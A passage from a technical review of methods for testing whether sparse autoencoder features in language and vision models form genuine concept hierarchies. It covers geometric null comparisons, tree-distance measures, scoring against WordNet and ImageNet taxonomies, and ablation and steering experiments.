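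| Vectors | Words used for each estimate | Cosine similarity of parent and refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Real, true parent | all, or 70% chosen separately for each concept | near 0 |
| Real, random parent | the same | far from 0 |
| Shuffled, true parent | all | near 0 |
| Shuffled, true parent | 70% chosen separately for each concept | about −0.2 |

The random parent is a weak control. Almost any data would pass, since two unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles give −0.71. The third row supports the critics, because nested word lists produce the right angle even when the vectors have no meaning.

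The last row is the best evidence for Park and colleagues. Choosing words separately for each concept breaks the nesting, and only the real vectors still pass. When the parent has twice as many words as the child, the expected value for averages of random orthogonal vectors is −0.24, close to the −0.2 from the shuffled vectors. Real vectors do better because the words left out have something in common with the words kept. A comment from the critics' side in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the earlier version of the criticism, calls the new controls much better.

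The finding that animal words share a direction, which a sample of them can reveal, still holds. The right angle between a refinement and its parent adds little evidence, since in 2,048 dimensions a refinement in a random direction would also be nearly at right angles to its parent. The criticism applies fully to the triangle plots and the experiment with added vectors, because both still use estimates from all the words.

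### Distances on a tree

Other tests need no parent labels. On a tree whose branches have lengths, only one path connects any two points, and its length is the distance between them. *Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning* (2025) calls these additive tree distances. A set of distances fits some tree exactly if every four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ meet the four-point condition. Of the three sums

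$$d(a,b) + d(c,d), \qquad d(a,c) + d(b,d), \qquad d(a,d) + d(b,c),$$

the two largest must be equal.

Suppose two dog breeds are a distance of 2 apart, two cat breeds are also 2 apart, and each dog breed is 6 from each cat breed. The four breeds can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the pairs gives 4, 12 and 12. The two largest sums are equal, so the four-point condition holds. Half the difference between the smallest and largest sums is 4, which is the length of the inner branch that separates dogs from cats.

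Gromov hyperbolicity, written $\delta$, measures how badly the condition fails. For four points, it is half the difference between the two largest sums, and for a whole set, it is the largest value over all choices of four points. If one of the distances between a dog and a cat falls from 6 to 5, the sums become 4, 11 and 12, and $\delta$ is 0.5. Because $\delta$ grows with the scale of the data, researchers need to divide it by a typical or maximum distance before comparing two sets.

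Cophenetic correlation instead measures how well a particular tree fits the distances. After clustering the points, a researcher notes the distance at which each pair first joins the same group and correlates these values with the original distances. In the altered example, average clustering joins the dogs at 2, the cats at 2, and the two groups at 5.75, which gives a correlation of 0.98. However, two tight groups far apart are enough to produce a high value, even without several levels of hierarchy.

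Nor does a $\delta$ of zero require a hierarchy:

| Four points | Distances | The three sums | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs and two cats | 2 within a pair, 6 across | 4, 12, 12 | 0 |
| Four unrelated concepts | all 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 0 |
| Four successive years on a straight line | 1, 2 or 3 | 2, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Four hues, measured around a circle | 1 to a neighbor, 2 across | 2, 2, 4 | 1 |

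The unrelated concepts fit a star, a tree in which each point has its own branch from a single center. Random directions in a high-dimensional space form almost exactly this shape. In 2,304 dimensions, two random unit vectors are about 1.41 apart, give or take 0.015, and four of them typically have a $\delta$ of about 0.01. That is less than 1% of the distance between them, whereas in the altered example $\delta$ was 8% of the largest distance. By this measure, random directions are more tree-like than a real hierarchy with one inaccurate distance.

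Checking the length of the inner branch identifies a star, because that length is zero or close to it. The check doesn't rule out the line of years, which has an inner branch of length 1 but no general and specific concepts. The circle of hues fails the condition, so $\delta$ can rule out at least some of the curved arrangements that SAEs split into pieces. The condition also doesn't determine where the top of the tree is.

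### Null comparisons for geometry

Comparing SAE decoder directions with completely random ones is too weak a test for a tree, because real directions are spread unevenly. Li and colleagues found that the variance of decoder directions along their main axes follows a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. A suitable baseline is a set of random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, which preserves the main axes and the uneven spread but removes any finer grouping. If a tree fitted to these random vectors has inner branches as long as those in a tree fitted to the real ones, the spread alone explains the apparent tree.

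The right null depends on the score being tested. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses two. For classifier accuracy, it shuffles the labels and leaves the vectors unchanged. For scores that depend on directions shared between conditions, it reorders the dimensions separately within each condition, which keeps the statistics of each condition's values but breaks the shared directions.

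A second comparison shuffles which parent is assigned to each child without changing any vectors. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) applies it to vision-language models that use hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the center, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. One of its scores is the share of pairs in which the child is farther from the center than its parent. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 20 parents, moving the children outward eventually put every child farther out than every parent, so the score approached 100% for both true and shuffled parents. Like the order of latents in a Matryoshka SAE, such a score can't identify a child's parent.

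The third comparison uses a network with random weights, run on the same text. Heap and colleagues did this for SAEs and found that interpretability scores were often close to those for trained networks, but they didn't measure hierarchy. A tree computed from an untrained network wouldn't necessarily be a star, because attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier words into each activation vector. Words that appear in similar contexts could therefore end up with similar vectors without any training.

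Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the Jacobian, a table of how much each latent after a computation changes with each latent before it. These tables were sparser in trained networks than in networks with re-initialized weights, even with ordinary SAEs. Training SAEs for sparse Jacobians also increased sparsity more on trained networks than on random ones. This suggests comparing parent and child latents by their effects on later latents as well as by their directions, though it isn't a test of hierarchy either.

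### A tree from word counts

A result can pass all of these comparisons and still originate in the text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from how often words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, they compute

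$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

This co-occurrence measure is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 for words that appear together three times as often. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. In a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve gives 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower".

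Nava and Wyart prove that if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on their distance in a regular tree, and falls as that distance grows, the main axes of the resulting word vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. The first axis reflects only depth. The next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words each under every eligible WordNet concept. The predicted axes matched those of word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, much better than they did with the words shuffled. The predicted axes also matched those of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

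Vectors built from the fitted curve also passed Park and colleagues' test. The refinements were nearly at right angles to their parents, while shuffled parents gave clearly different angles. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry needn't come from a mechanism specific to hierarchy. But the curve takes WordNet distances as its input, so passing the test shows that tree-shaped co-occurrence is sufficient, not that raw word counts would also pass. The theory also ignores context and leaves out ambiguous words.

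Their fitted curve also implies that such a tree would have short inner branches. Siblings such as "bird" and "fish" are 1.90 apart, and "bird" and "flower" are 1.98 apart. The two largest sums are equal, so $\delta$ is zero, but the inner branch is only 0.08 long, or 4% of the larger distance. For comparison, the distance between two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions varies by about 1%. It would be hard to tell this tree from a star using $\delta$ alone.

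Gemma learned this geometry, so it is a property of the network as well as of the text. But neither Park and colleagues' test nor the coarse-to-fine axes can show whether the network uses "animal" as a separate variable or has only learned which words occur together. Shuffling the labels doesn't separate these possibilities, because it destroys both the text's tree and the network's.

Geometry can still provide information that counts of joint firings miss. "Corgi" and "poodle" latents seldom fire on the same token, so these counts reveal little about what they share, but their directions can reveal a common component. That component can also be evidence of a parent lost to absorption. In Park and colleagues' theory, vector length indicates which concept is the parent, because the child's vector is the parent's plus a refinement at right angles to it, which makes the child's longer. Many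 SAEs lose this information because they fix decoder vectors at length 1. Length is also weak evidence by itself. The average of a few random vectors is longer than the average of many, so a narrow category would tend to have the longer vector anyway.

### Trees from biology

Evolution and cell division produce trees that don't depend on language or human categories, which makes them a useful test case. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) compares two models that generate biological sequences, one with a flat latent space and one with a hyperbolic one. Both reproduced the diversity of the sequences and the statistical relations among several sites at once, but the hyperbolic model represented deep branches of the evolutionary tree better.

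The hyperbolic model imposes structure because its designers chose a space suited to trees. The study of cell lineages likewise bases its training objectives on tree distances. Both show that the right geometry can help a model recover a tree, but not that a network trained without such geometry would develop a tree-like structure.

To test that, a researcher could train a network on DNA without giving it a tree, then compare the distances between its vectors for different species with the distances on the evolutionary tree. One null comparison would shuffle the species names. A second would use distances computed directly from the DNA, since related species have similar sequences and even a simple count of differences recovers much of the tree. The network's distances would have to match the tree more closely than that count does to be evidence that the network had added something.

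## Comparison with WordNet and other human taxonomies

WordNet, from which Park and colleagues took the concepts for their geometric test, can also be used to check a feature hierarchy. It groups English words into sets that share a meaning, called synsets, and links each synset to more general ones, called its hypernyms, by the relation "is a". For example, a Pembroke corgi is a corgi and a corgi is a dog, so "dog" is a hypernym of both "corgi" and "Pembroke corgi".

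ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, takes its classes from WordNet. The commonly used version has 1,000 classes. These are the leaves of a tree whose inner nodes are their WordNet ancestors, so a photograph labeled "Pembroke" also counts as a picture of a corgi, a dog and an animal.

### Scoring a hierarchy

A comparison with a taxonomy takes four steps:

1. **Match latents to concepts.** For each latent, find the concept whose labeled inputs agree best with the latent's firings, for example by F1 score. If even the best score is low, leave the latent unmatched.
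2. **List ancestor pairs.** Write down every pair in which one concept is above the other at any distance, both in the taxonomy and in the method's hierarchy.
3. **Compute precision and recall.** Precision is the share of the method's pairs that the taxonomy contains. Recall is the share of the taxonomy's pairs that the method found.
4. **Shuffle.** Reassign the concept names at random among the matched latents and compute both scores again.

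Suppose the taxonomy has "dog" and "cat" under "animal", and "corgi" under "dog". That makes four ancestor pairs: animal–dog, animal–cat, animal–corgi and dog–corgi. A dictionary has one latent for each of these concepts and a fifth that fires on wet fur, which is not in the taxonomy. The method places "dog" under "animal" and puts both "corgi" and "wet fur" under "dog". It gives "cat" no parent, perhaps because of absorption. This hierarchy has five ancestor pairs, three of which are in the taxonomy.

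| Score | Pairs with "wet fur" left out | Pairs with "wet fur" counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Precision after shuffling, on average | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall after shuffling, on average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shuffled scores are above zero because 4 of the 12 possible ordered pairs of concepts are true ancestor pairs, so a random pair is right a third of the time. Precision looks perfect here because it leaves out unmatched latents. A method could therefore get high precision while producing many latents that match nothing, so researchers should also report how many latents went unmatched. Recall depends on which intermediate concepts the taxonomy includes. If it also had "mammal" between "animal" and its two children, it would have eight pairs, and recall would fall to 0.38 even though the dictionary hadn't changed.

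A plain shuffle of latent names is also easy to beat, because a method that always places frequent latents above rare ones gets the direction of many links right without identifying which parent belongs to which child. A stricter baseline would swap names only among latents that fire about equally often.

Researchers can also compare the number of steps between two concepts in each hierarchy. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work of this kind on BERT, an older language model. Limisiewicz and Mareček used a probe to predict a word's depth in WordNet, and its path distance to other words, from only about 20 dimensions of BERT's vectors. But Ravichander and colleagues warned that such probes can give inflated scores, and concluded that BERT doesn't represent hypernymy consistently. A probe trained on WordNet labels can find the taxonomy in vectors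 whose main structure is quite different, so its success is weak evidence about whether an SAE should find the same tree.

### Results for image models

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared individual latents with the ImageNet tree. They trained a flat SAE with an L1 penalty and 12,288 latents on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2. The input to each SAE was the class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image.

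For each latent, Olson and colleagues listed the classes on which it fires and found their lowest common hypernym, the smallest node that contains all of them. Ontological coverage is the share of that node's classes on which the latent fires. Unlike activation coverage, it involves only one latent. A latent that fires on ImageNet's two corgi classes has a coverage of 1. If it also fires on toy poodles, the lowest common hypernym becomes "dog", which has over 100 classes, and coverage drops below 0.03. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray class can sharply lower the score of an otherwise coherent latent. A latent that fires on a single class always scores 1, so the score is informative only for latents that fire on several classes.

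At layer 24, most latents fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. The best exception fired on 7 bird species, about an eighth of ImageNet's birds. Later layers had more latents with high coverage, and at layer 36, 90 latents covered a group of several classes exactly. These groups included whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion says that early layers align better, which contradicts these results and is presumably a slip.)

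Olson and colleagues report no shuffled baseline, but chance probably doesn't explain the 90 latents. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 500 of the 499,500 pairs of leaves can be the only two leaves under a node. Even if each of the 12,288 latents fired on two random classes, only about 12 would have a coverage of 1. The method alone probably doesn't explain the result either, because the SAE settings and photographs were the same at every layer and the early layers gave no such result.

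Visual similarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Whales look alike, and so do woodwind instruments. A network that grouped photographs by appearance would match WordNet here without representing the "is a" relation. A better baseline would use groups of classes that look equally similar but don't form a WordNet node. The study also scored latents one at a time and didn't link them to each other. It is evidence that a flat dictionary can contain parent latents, which matters for inferring a hierarchy, but it doesn't test whether anyone could attach the right children to them.

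In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used the biological taxonomy of iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most strongly and averaged the depth of the lowest common ancestor over all pairs. A depth of 2 means that two images share a phylum but not a class.

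| Block of latents | Taxonomic level it was sized for | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kingdom | 3.33 |
| 2 | Phylum | 2.92 |
| 3 | Class | 3.85 |
| 4 | Order | 3.86 |
| 5 | Family | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the Matryoshka order can align with the human taxonomy. The alignment is loose, since the blocks' averages span little more than one taxonomic level and the second block is more general than the first. The three latents in the first block should each cover something like a kingdom, but the images that activated each one most strongly typically shared a biological class. Using only these images probably makes latents look more specific than they are. The test also lacks a flat SAE for comparison, and the Matryoshka loss would tend to make later blocks more specific whether or not their concepts followed biology.

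Grandien and colleagues checked their scores on ImageNet's human-made class hierarchy instead of on an SAE. They treated each class as a perfect latent that fired on exactly the images in that class, using up to 1,000 images per class. The hierarchy's abstractness score was 0.94, so in nearly every parent-child link the child's images were more alike than the parent's. Its sibling similarity score was 0.86.

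The first number shows that the abstractness score fits a real taxonomy, but it would probably fit a scrambled one too. If "animal" contained random classes such as teapots and warships, its images would be even less alike, and each child would still look more specific than its parent. Sibling similarity could reveal the scrambling, but it needs a baseline, which the ImageNet check doesn't include. In the SAE experiments, random latents scored from 0.02 to 0.85, depending on the network and type of SAE.

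### Results for language models

The closest studies of language models do not score an SAE's parent–child links against WordNet. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used linear probes and SAE latents to study hypernymy and its reverse, hyponymy, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that hypernymy is encoded redundantly, while hyponymy relies on a more compact set of latents. These findings concern how a network represents the relation between two words, which it could do well even if its SAE's latents did not form a sensible tree.

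*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examines links between latents, some of them across layers, but doesn't use a human taxonomy. It calls a link taxonomic if the two latents share at least half of their top eight tokens, and predictive otherwise. By this rule, 99.6% of one group of 916 links and 95.2% of another 3,409 were predictive. The paper concludes that the structure is compositional and that one latent mostly predicts the context in which another fires.

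The rule is too strict to show that taxonomic links are rare. An "animal" latent might respond most to "animal", "creature" and "wildlife", while its "corgi" child responds to spellings of "corgi". The two would share no top tokens, so the rule would classify their "is a" link as predictive rather than taxonomic. Matching the latents to WordNet concepts would have classified this pair correctly.

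### Why agreement is weak evidence

Even a score against WordNet well above the shuffled baseline would not show where the tree came from, because the data already contains the taxonomy. Text describes corgis as dogs, and people collected ImageNet's photographs class by class from WordNet's list. An SAE trained on those photographs receives clusters that WordNet helped to define, whatever network processes them.

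The names given to latents can bring more of the human taxonomy into the comparison. If a language model labels two latents "dog" and "corgi", a comparison based on the labels will count the link between them as correct even if the "corgi" latent fires on only a few corgis and many other things. An LLM judge, such as the one that assessed the links in the Luo HSAE, has the same problem. Luo and colleagues also describe one of their trees as a "clear conceptual taxonomy" based on examples and labels. Matching latents to concepts by which labeled inputs they fire on avoids the problem with names but still depends on human categories.

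A tree prior can also push the result toward a human taxonomy, because both have few general concepts and many specific ones. Pach and colleagues also copied the number of latents at each level from a biological taxonomy. If their SAE had matched that taxonomy closely, part of the match would have come from those numbers. This bias is less likely in an inferred hierarchy, unless the researcher picks its threshold by eye.

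### What disagreement can reveal

Some errors are more informative than correct answers, because a link that no human taxonomy contains can't have come from one. The best example is the "pool" family in CLIP, which Grandien and colleagues inferred from an SAE with nested sparsity levels. It groups billiards with swimming pools and fishing ponds, and the billiards latent splits again into two.

WordNet treats a pool of water and the game of pool as separate meanings. If "pool" is matched to the water sense, its link to billiards counts as an error and lowers precision. The link probably comes from CLIP's captions, which use one word for both. Ponds and swimming pools both contain water, so only the billiards link needs this explanation. One test would be to train CLIP on French captions, which use *piscine* and *billard*, with the same images and SAE settings. If the captions are the cause,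 billiards should no longer be grouped with ponds and swimming pools.

Other errors suggest different causes. The same SAE put angels under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers, which suggests that appearance matters more than category. It also put eggs under chickens, alongside roosters and hens, possibly because eggs and chickens often appear together in the data.

A hierarchy imposed during training can also depart from human taxonomies. For the word "Bayesian", Muchane and colleagues show a parent latent that responds to "Ba" and "ba", with a child that responds to "BAY", "bays", "Bayesian" and the French word "baie". This family follows spelling, but it fired only weakly on "Bayesian" (0.09), while a latent for mathematical terms such as "Jacobian" and "Dirichlet" fired at 6.1.

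Many disagreements with human taxonomies are just noise. Grandien and colleagues found a parent latent for birds in flight whose children covered the moon, plants and birds, with little connection among them. An unexpected grouping is informative only if it is coherent, recurs across random seeds, and has a proposed cause that can be tested.

### Limits of WordNet as a standard

A concept in WordNet can have more than one parent. It places "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", so any design that allows only one parent per child must miss one of these links and lose recall.

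WordNet's depth is also uneven. The path from "dog" to "animal" takes seven steps through "canine", "carnivore", "mammal" and others, but only two through "domestic animal". A feature hierarchy that puts "dog" directly under "animal" would score badly on distances and direct parent links. Scoring ancestor pairs would penalize it less, since "animal" is above "dog" by either route, but gives deep branches more weight. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dogs, and each has over a dozen ancestors, so a method that handles dogs well gets a large advantage. Averaging the score over branches would reduce that advantage.

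Many latents have no place in WordNet, which has "is a" links for nouns and verbs but leaves out conjunctions and most other grammatical words. *Features have life history* describes a latent for words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "Although", "Despite" and "If". This latent could have sensible children for contrast and condition, but WordNet can't be used to check them. Latents for base64 strings and for words that start with S have the same problem. A WordNet score therefore covers only part of a language model's dictionary, and probably the part where human categories work best.

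An unmatched latent may also be coherent in a way that people have no word for. Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activate a latent as a concept, so whether that set looks like a mixture depends on the human vocabulary. A latent that fires on tigers and cars would match no useful WordNet node, but comparing it with WordNet can't show whether it is a meaningless mixture or tracks a pattern that both share.

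### A comparison of imposed and inferred hierarchies

These limits matter less when comparing two methods, because both are judged against the same incomplete standard. The comparison needs an imposed and an inferred hierarchy built from the same network activations, with the same number of latents and a similar L0. A researcher would match latents to concepts by when the latents fire, using the same threshold for both methods, and score the same number of links from each hierarchy. They would then report each hierarchy's precision and recall over ancestor pairs alongside its own shuffled baseline.

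None of the studies above does this. Olson and colleagues tested flat SAEs without links, and Pach and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE but not a flat one. Grandien and colleagues come closest because they have both kinds of hierarchy for the same networks and have already scored the ImageNet tree. They would only need to run the labeled photographs through their SAEs.

Reporting precision and recall separately would help, because the two approaches should fail differently. If flat training loses parent features to absorption, the inferred hierarchy should have low recall, but most of the links it does recover should be correct. An imposed hierarchy should have lower precision if its design forces links between unrelated features. If the imposed hierarchy scores higher on both measures, repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the advantage came from the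 data and the tree prior.

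## Whether the network uses the hierarchy: intervention tests

A tree of features can fit the activations, the geometry and WordNet even if the network doesn't use it to compute anything. To find out whether later layers use "animal" separately from "dog", a researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed and measure the effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the general point that evidence from activations alone doesn't establish that a feature contributes to the output.

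### Two networks with the same activations

Suppose two networks both represent a dog as $a + d$ and a cat as $a + c$. Here $a$ is the "animal" direction, $d$ and $c$ are the refinements that make an animal a dog or a cat, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. Later layers turn the activation $x$ into scores for outputs such as "barks" and "breathes". Both networks compute "barks" as $d^{\top}x$, but they compute "breathes" differently:

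- The parent network reads the shared direction, $a^{\top}x$.
- The leaf network reads the separate animals, $(d + c)^{\top}x$, and never uses $a$.

On ordinary text the two networks behave identically, since "breathes" scores 1 for dogs and cats and 0 for commas in both. Their activations are identical too, so an SAE trained on either would have the same latents, the same activation coverage and the same decoder angles. Editing the vector for "dog" separates them:

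| Edit to $a + d$ | Result | Parent network: "breathes", "barks" | Leaf network: "breathes", "barks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a + d$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Remove "animal" | $d$ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Remove "dog" | $a$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Swap "dog" for "cat" | $a + c$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Swap "dog" for "oak" | $a + o$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the parent network, removing the "animal" feature degrades the output common to all animals but not the output that distinguishes dogs from cats. In the leaf network, removing "animal" has no effect, while removing "dog" destroys both outputs.

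Replacing "dog" with "cat" doesn't separate the parent network from the leaf network. The parent network keeps the common output, as it should, but so does the leaf network, because the result is the normal vector for a cat. This swap mainly checks that the edit changed only what distinguishes the two animals. A swap that separates the networks must introduce a refinement that the leaf network doesn't count as an animal, such as the one for "oak" ($o$ in the table).

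A real network could well combine the two formulas. If it computed "breathes" as 70% of the first formula and 30% of the second, removing "animal" would lower the score from 1 to 0.3. The test therefore measures how much the network relies on the parent feature.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives a convenient form of the edit, which for one latent with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $w_i$ is

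$$x' = x + (s - 1)\,z_i\,w_i.$$

Setting $s = 0$ removes the latent, $s = 1$ leaves the vector unchanged, and a value above 1 strengthens the latent. The formula changes only the latent's contribution and keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction would change the output even without an ablation. Mean-ablation, a milder variant, sets the latent to its average value instead of zero.

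Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation, whether or not the latent is active. It tests whether the feature is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the output depends on the feature. An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs and copies part of one input's activation into the other's. For example, it might copy the "cat" refinement into the activation for a sentence about a dog.

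Ablation can miss a feature that the network uses. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons. Other latents may carry the same information as the ablated one, and later layers may get the information from another token. In "the dog wagged its tail", later layers could recover "animal" from "tail" after a researcher removed it from "dog". A fair test should therefore remove the parent's component at every token that carries it.

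Steering avoids this problem but produces activations that may never occur in normal use. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reviews earlier work reporting that steering's effects can also vary between prompts and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Results from a few prompts are therefore weak evidence for or against a parent feature.

The location of the edit also matters. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to rate a word and edits the vector at that word rather than at the final token, where the answer appears. The edit can then affect the answer only if later layers use it. Park and colleagues' experiment with an "animal" vector added it at the last step of the network, so there were no later layers to use it.

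### Why an absorbed child spoils the test

A flat dictionary for the same parent network can absorb the parent feature. Its "animal" latent then has direction $a$ but does not activate on dogs, while its "dog" latent has the merged direction $a + d$.

Ablating the "animal" latent on the word "dog" has no effect because the latent is already at zero, so "breathes" stays at 1, as it would in the leaf network. Ablating the "dog" latent removes both $a$ and $d$, so both outputs fall to 0, as they would in the leaf network. The parent network therefore fails both tests even though it reads "animal" separately.

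A swap can mislead in a similar way. If both children have absorbed the parent, replacing $a + d$ with $a + c$ keeps the common output only because the new latent contains its own copy of $a$. If only "dog" has absorbed it, replacing $a + d$ with $c$ removes the common output.

The repair is to edit directions and not whole latents. The silent "animal" latent still has a decoder direction close to $a$, so a researcher can remove the activation's component along it:

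$$x' = x - (a^{\top}x)\,a.$$

This turns $a + d$ into $d$ even though the latent never fired. Likewise, subtracting the component along $a$ from the merged child direction leaves only the refinement. Chanin and colleagues did the equivalent in the first-letter test. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, the latent no longer affected spelling.

Feature hedging causes the opposite error, making a real parent look unspecific. With the mixture from the earlier one-latent example, the "animal" latent points along $a + 0.41\,d$. Its best fit to a dog has a strength of about 1.21, so ablating it also removes roughly half of the "dog" refinement, and "barks" falls by half.

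### Controls

Almost any large edit damages a network somewhat, so the first control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) removed the most active SAE latents of a recurrent reasoning network and found that this damaged the network, but no more than removing random latents did. Without that comparison, the damage would have looked like evidence that the most active latents were special.

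The size of an edit has to be measured as the length of the change to the activation vector, because two latents can fire at very different strengths. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* sets the length of every edit to 33% of the length of the vector being edited.

Ablating an unrelated parent latent is a stricter control than ablating a random direction, because the network may be more sensitive to any direction it has learned. For the word "dog", a general latent that is active but unrelated to animals, such as one for nouns, is a better choice than "plant", which should be inactive there, so ablating it would have no effect.

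The tree also needs a null comparison. A researcher can shuffle the children among parents that fire about equally often, keeping the number of children under each parent the same. Suppose removing the true parents lowered their children's common outputs by 0.30 on average, and removing the shuffled parents lowered the same outputs by 0.25. Most of the effect would then not depend on which parent each child was linked to.

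An intervention on a parent feature should score higher when it leaves untargeted outputs unchanged. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the targeted output by the average change in all other outputs, and treats a ratio near 1 as indistinguishable from general damage. For a parent, the numerator would be the change in outputs common to its children, and the denominator would be the change in outputs that distinguish the children from each other. The researcher should choose both sets of outputs before the intervention, based on the unedited network's behavior.

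Keeping the edits close to normal activations is the hardest condition to meet. If every dog is an animal, no text activates the "dog" feature without the "animal" feature, so the decisive edit in the table produces a vector that never occurs in normal use. The network might then fail only because the vector is unusual.

Small edits help, because the strength of "animal" varies from text to text anyway. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) moves the activation a short way in both directions and divides the change in output by the distance. For the direction $a$ and an output $F$, this is

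$$T = \frac{F(x + \varepsilon a) - F(x - \varepsilon a)}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the standard deviation of the latent's score. In the example, the slope for "breathes" is 1 in the parent network and 0 in the leaf network, without anyone having to remove "animal" altogether. The method can still miss a parent that later layers treat as a switch, since a small change may not cross the threshold.

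### Experiments on parents and children

*HiPACE* reports the closest existing experiment. It added directions for WordNet families to Pythia-160m's layer 6 activations and measured the change in how strongly the model favored the correct parent category.

| Edit | Median change in the log-odds margin for the correct parent |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
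| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Add a random direction orthogonal to the family | −0.0009 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The reversed and random controls show that the direction matters. But the parent and child directions have the same effect, so the experiment can't show that the network uses the parent direction separately. The effects could also match because the child direction consists mostly of the component it shares with the parent, or because it has its own effect on the parent category. *HiPACE* therefore claims an effect only for the family as a whole, and says the two directions still need to be made orthogonal before they are compared.

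The effects are also small. A change of 0.0523 raises the odds by about 5%, and removing the parent direction has only a sixth of that effect. This is evidence that the direction can influence the output, but weak evidence that the model depends on it in ordinary text. The measurement covers only the parent category, so it can't be used to determine whether the edit changed the outputs that distinguish the children.

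The interventions in earlier sections don't settle whether the network uses the hierarchy either. The first-letter test covers only spelling, and Zhao and colleagues steered image captions by intervening only on child features.

Studies of property inheritance investigate the hierarchy without using a dictionary. A network that learns a new fact about birds might apply it equally to every bird, as expected if it uses a separate "bird" variable, or mainly to typical birds, as expected if it relies on overlap between representations. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) uses behavioral and causal methods to examine how these two factors interact.

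In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained models on a taxonomy they had invented. They made eight entities with nonsense names the leaves of a binary tree and gave each branching point two properties shared by every entity below it. They then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on data that included sentences stating the entities' properties but never mentioning the categories. These sentences made up roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens.

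After training, a property that a model had seen for only one entity became more likely for that entity's sibling than properties from other categories did. This advantage disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties. Clustering the activations recovered the full tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. It did not do so in either model before the new training. The tree therefore came from what the models learned, not from the clustering method or the spelling of the names.

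Even so, the results are consistent with a leaf network. If two siblings have directions with a similarity of 0.8, anything the network associates with one will partly carry over to the other, even without a parent variable. Sobotka and colleagues compare behavior and representations but do not edit activations in these experiments.

Their models would be well suited to intervention tests because the true tree is known and the version without shared properties provides a null comparison. With the same amount of data, larger models extended properties to siblings less, which Sobotka and colleagues tentatively attribute to their memorizing each fact separately. If this explanation is right, removing the parent component should do less harm in a larger model.

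No published study appears to have run such a test over a whole tree, whether imposed or inferred. Luo and colleagues mention steering at a chosen level of their hierarchy only as a future use. Muchane and colleagues report that adding one top-level latent, for magazines and news sites, promotes words such as "Forbes", "CNN" and "BBC". A parent should have this kind of shared effect, but they give only one example and did not compare it with the effects of the sublatents.

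### RAVEL and SCR

What does exist for both kinds of dictionary is a pair of benchmark scores from SAEBench. RAVEL uses entities with several known attributes, such as cities with a country, a language and a continent. It looks for latents whose editing changes the model's answer about one attribute, then checks whether the answer about another stays the same. The disentanglement score averages success at the two. (The appendix to the audit by Chanin describes the scores slightly differently, but its numbers fit this reading.)

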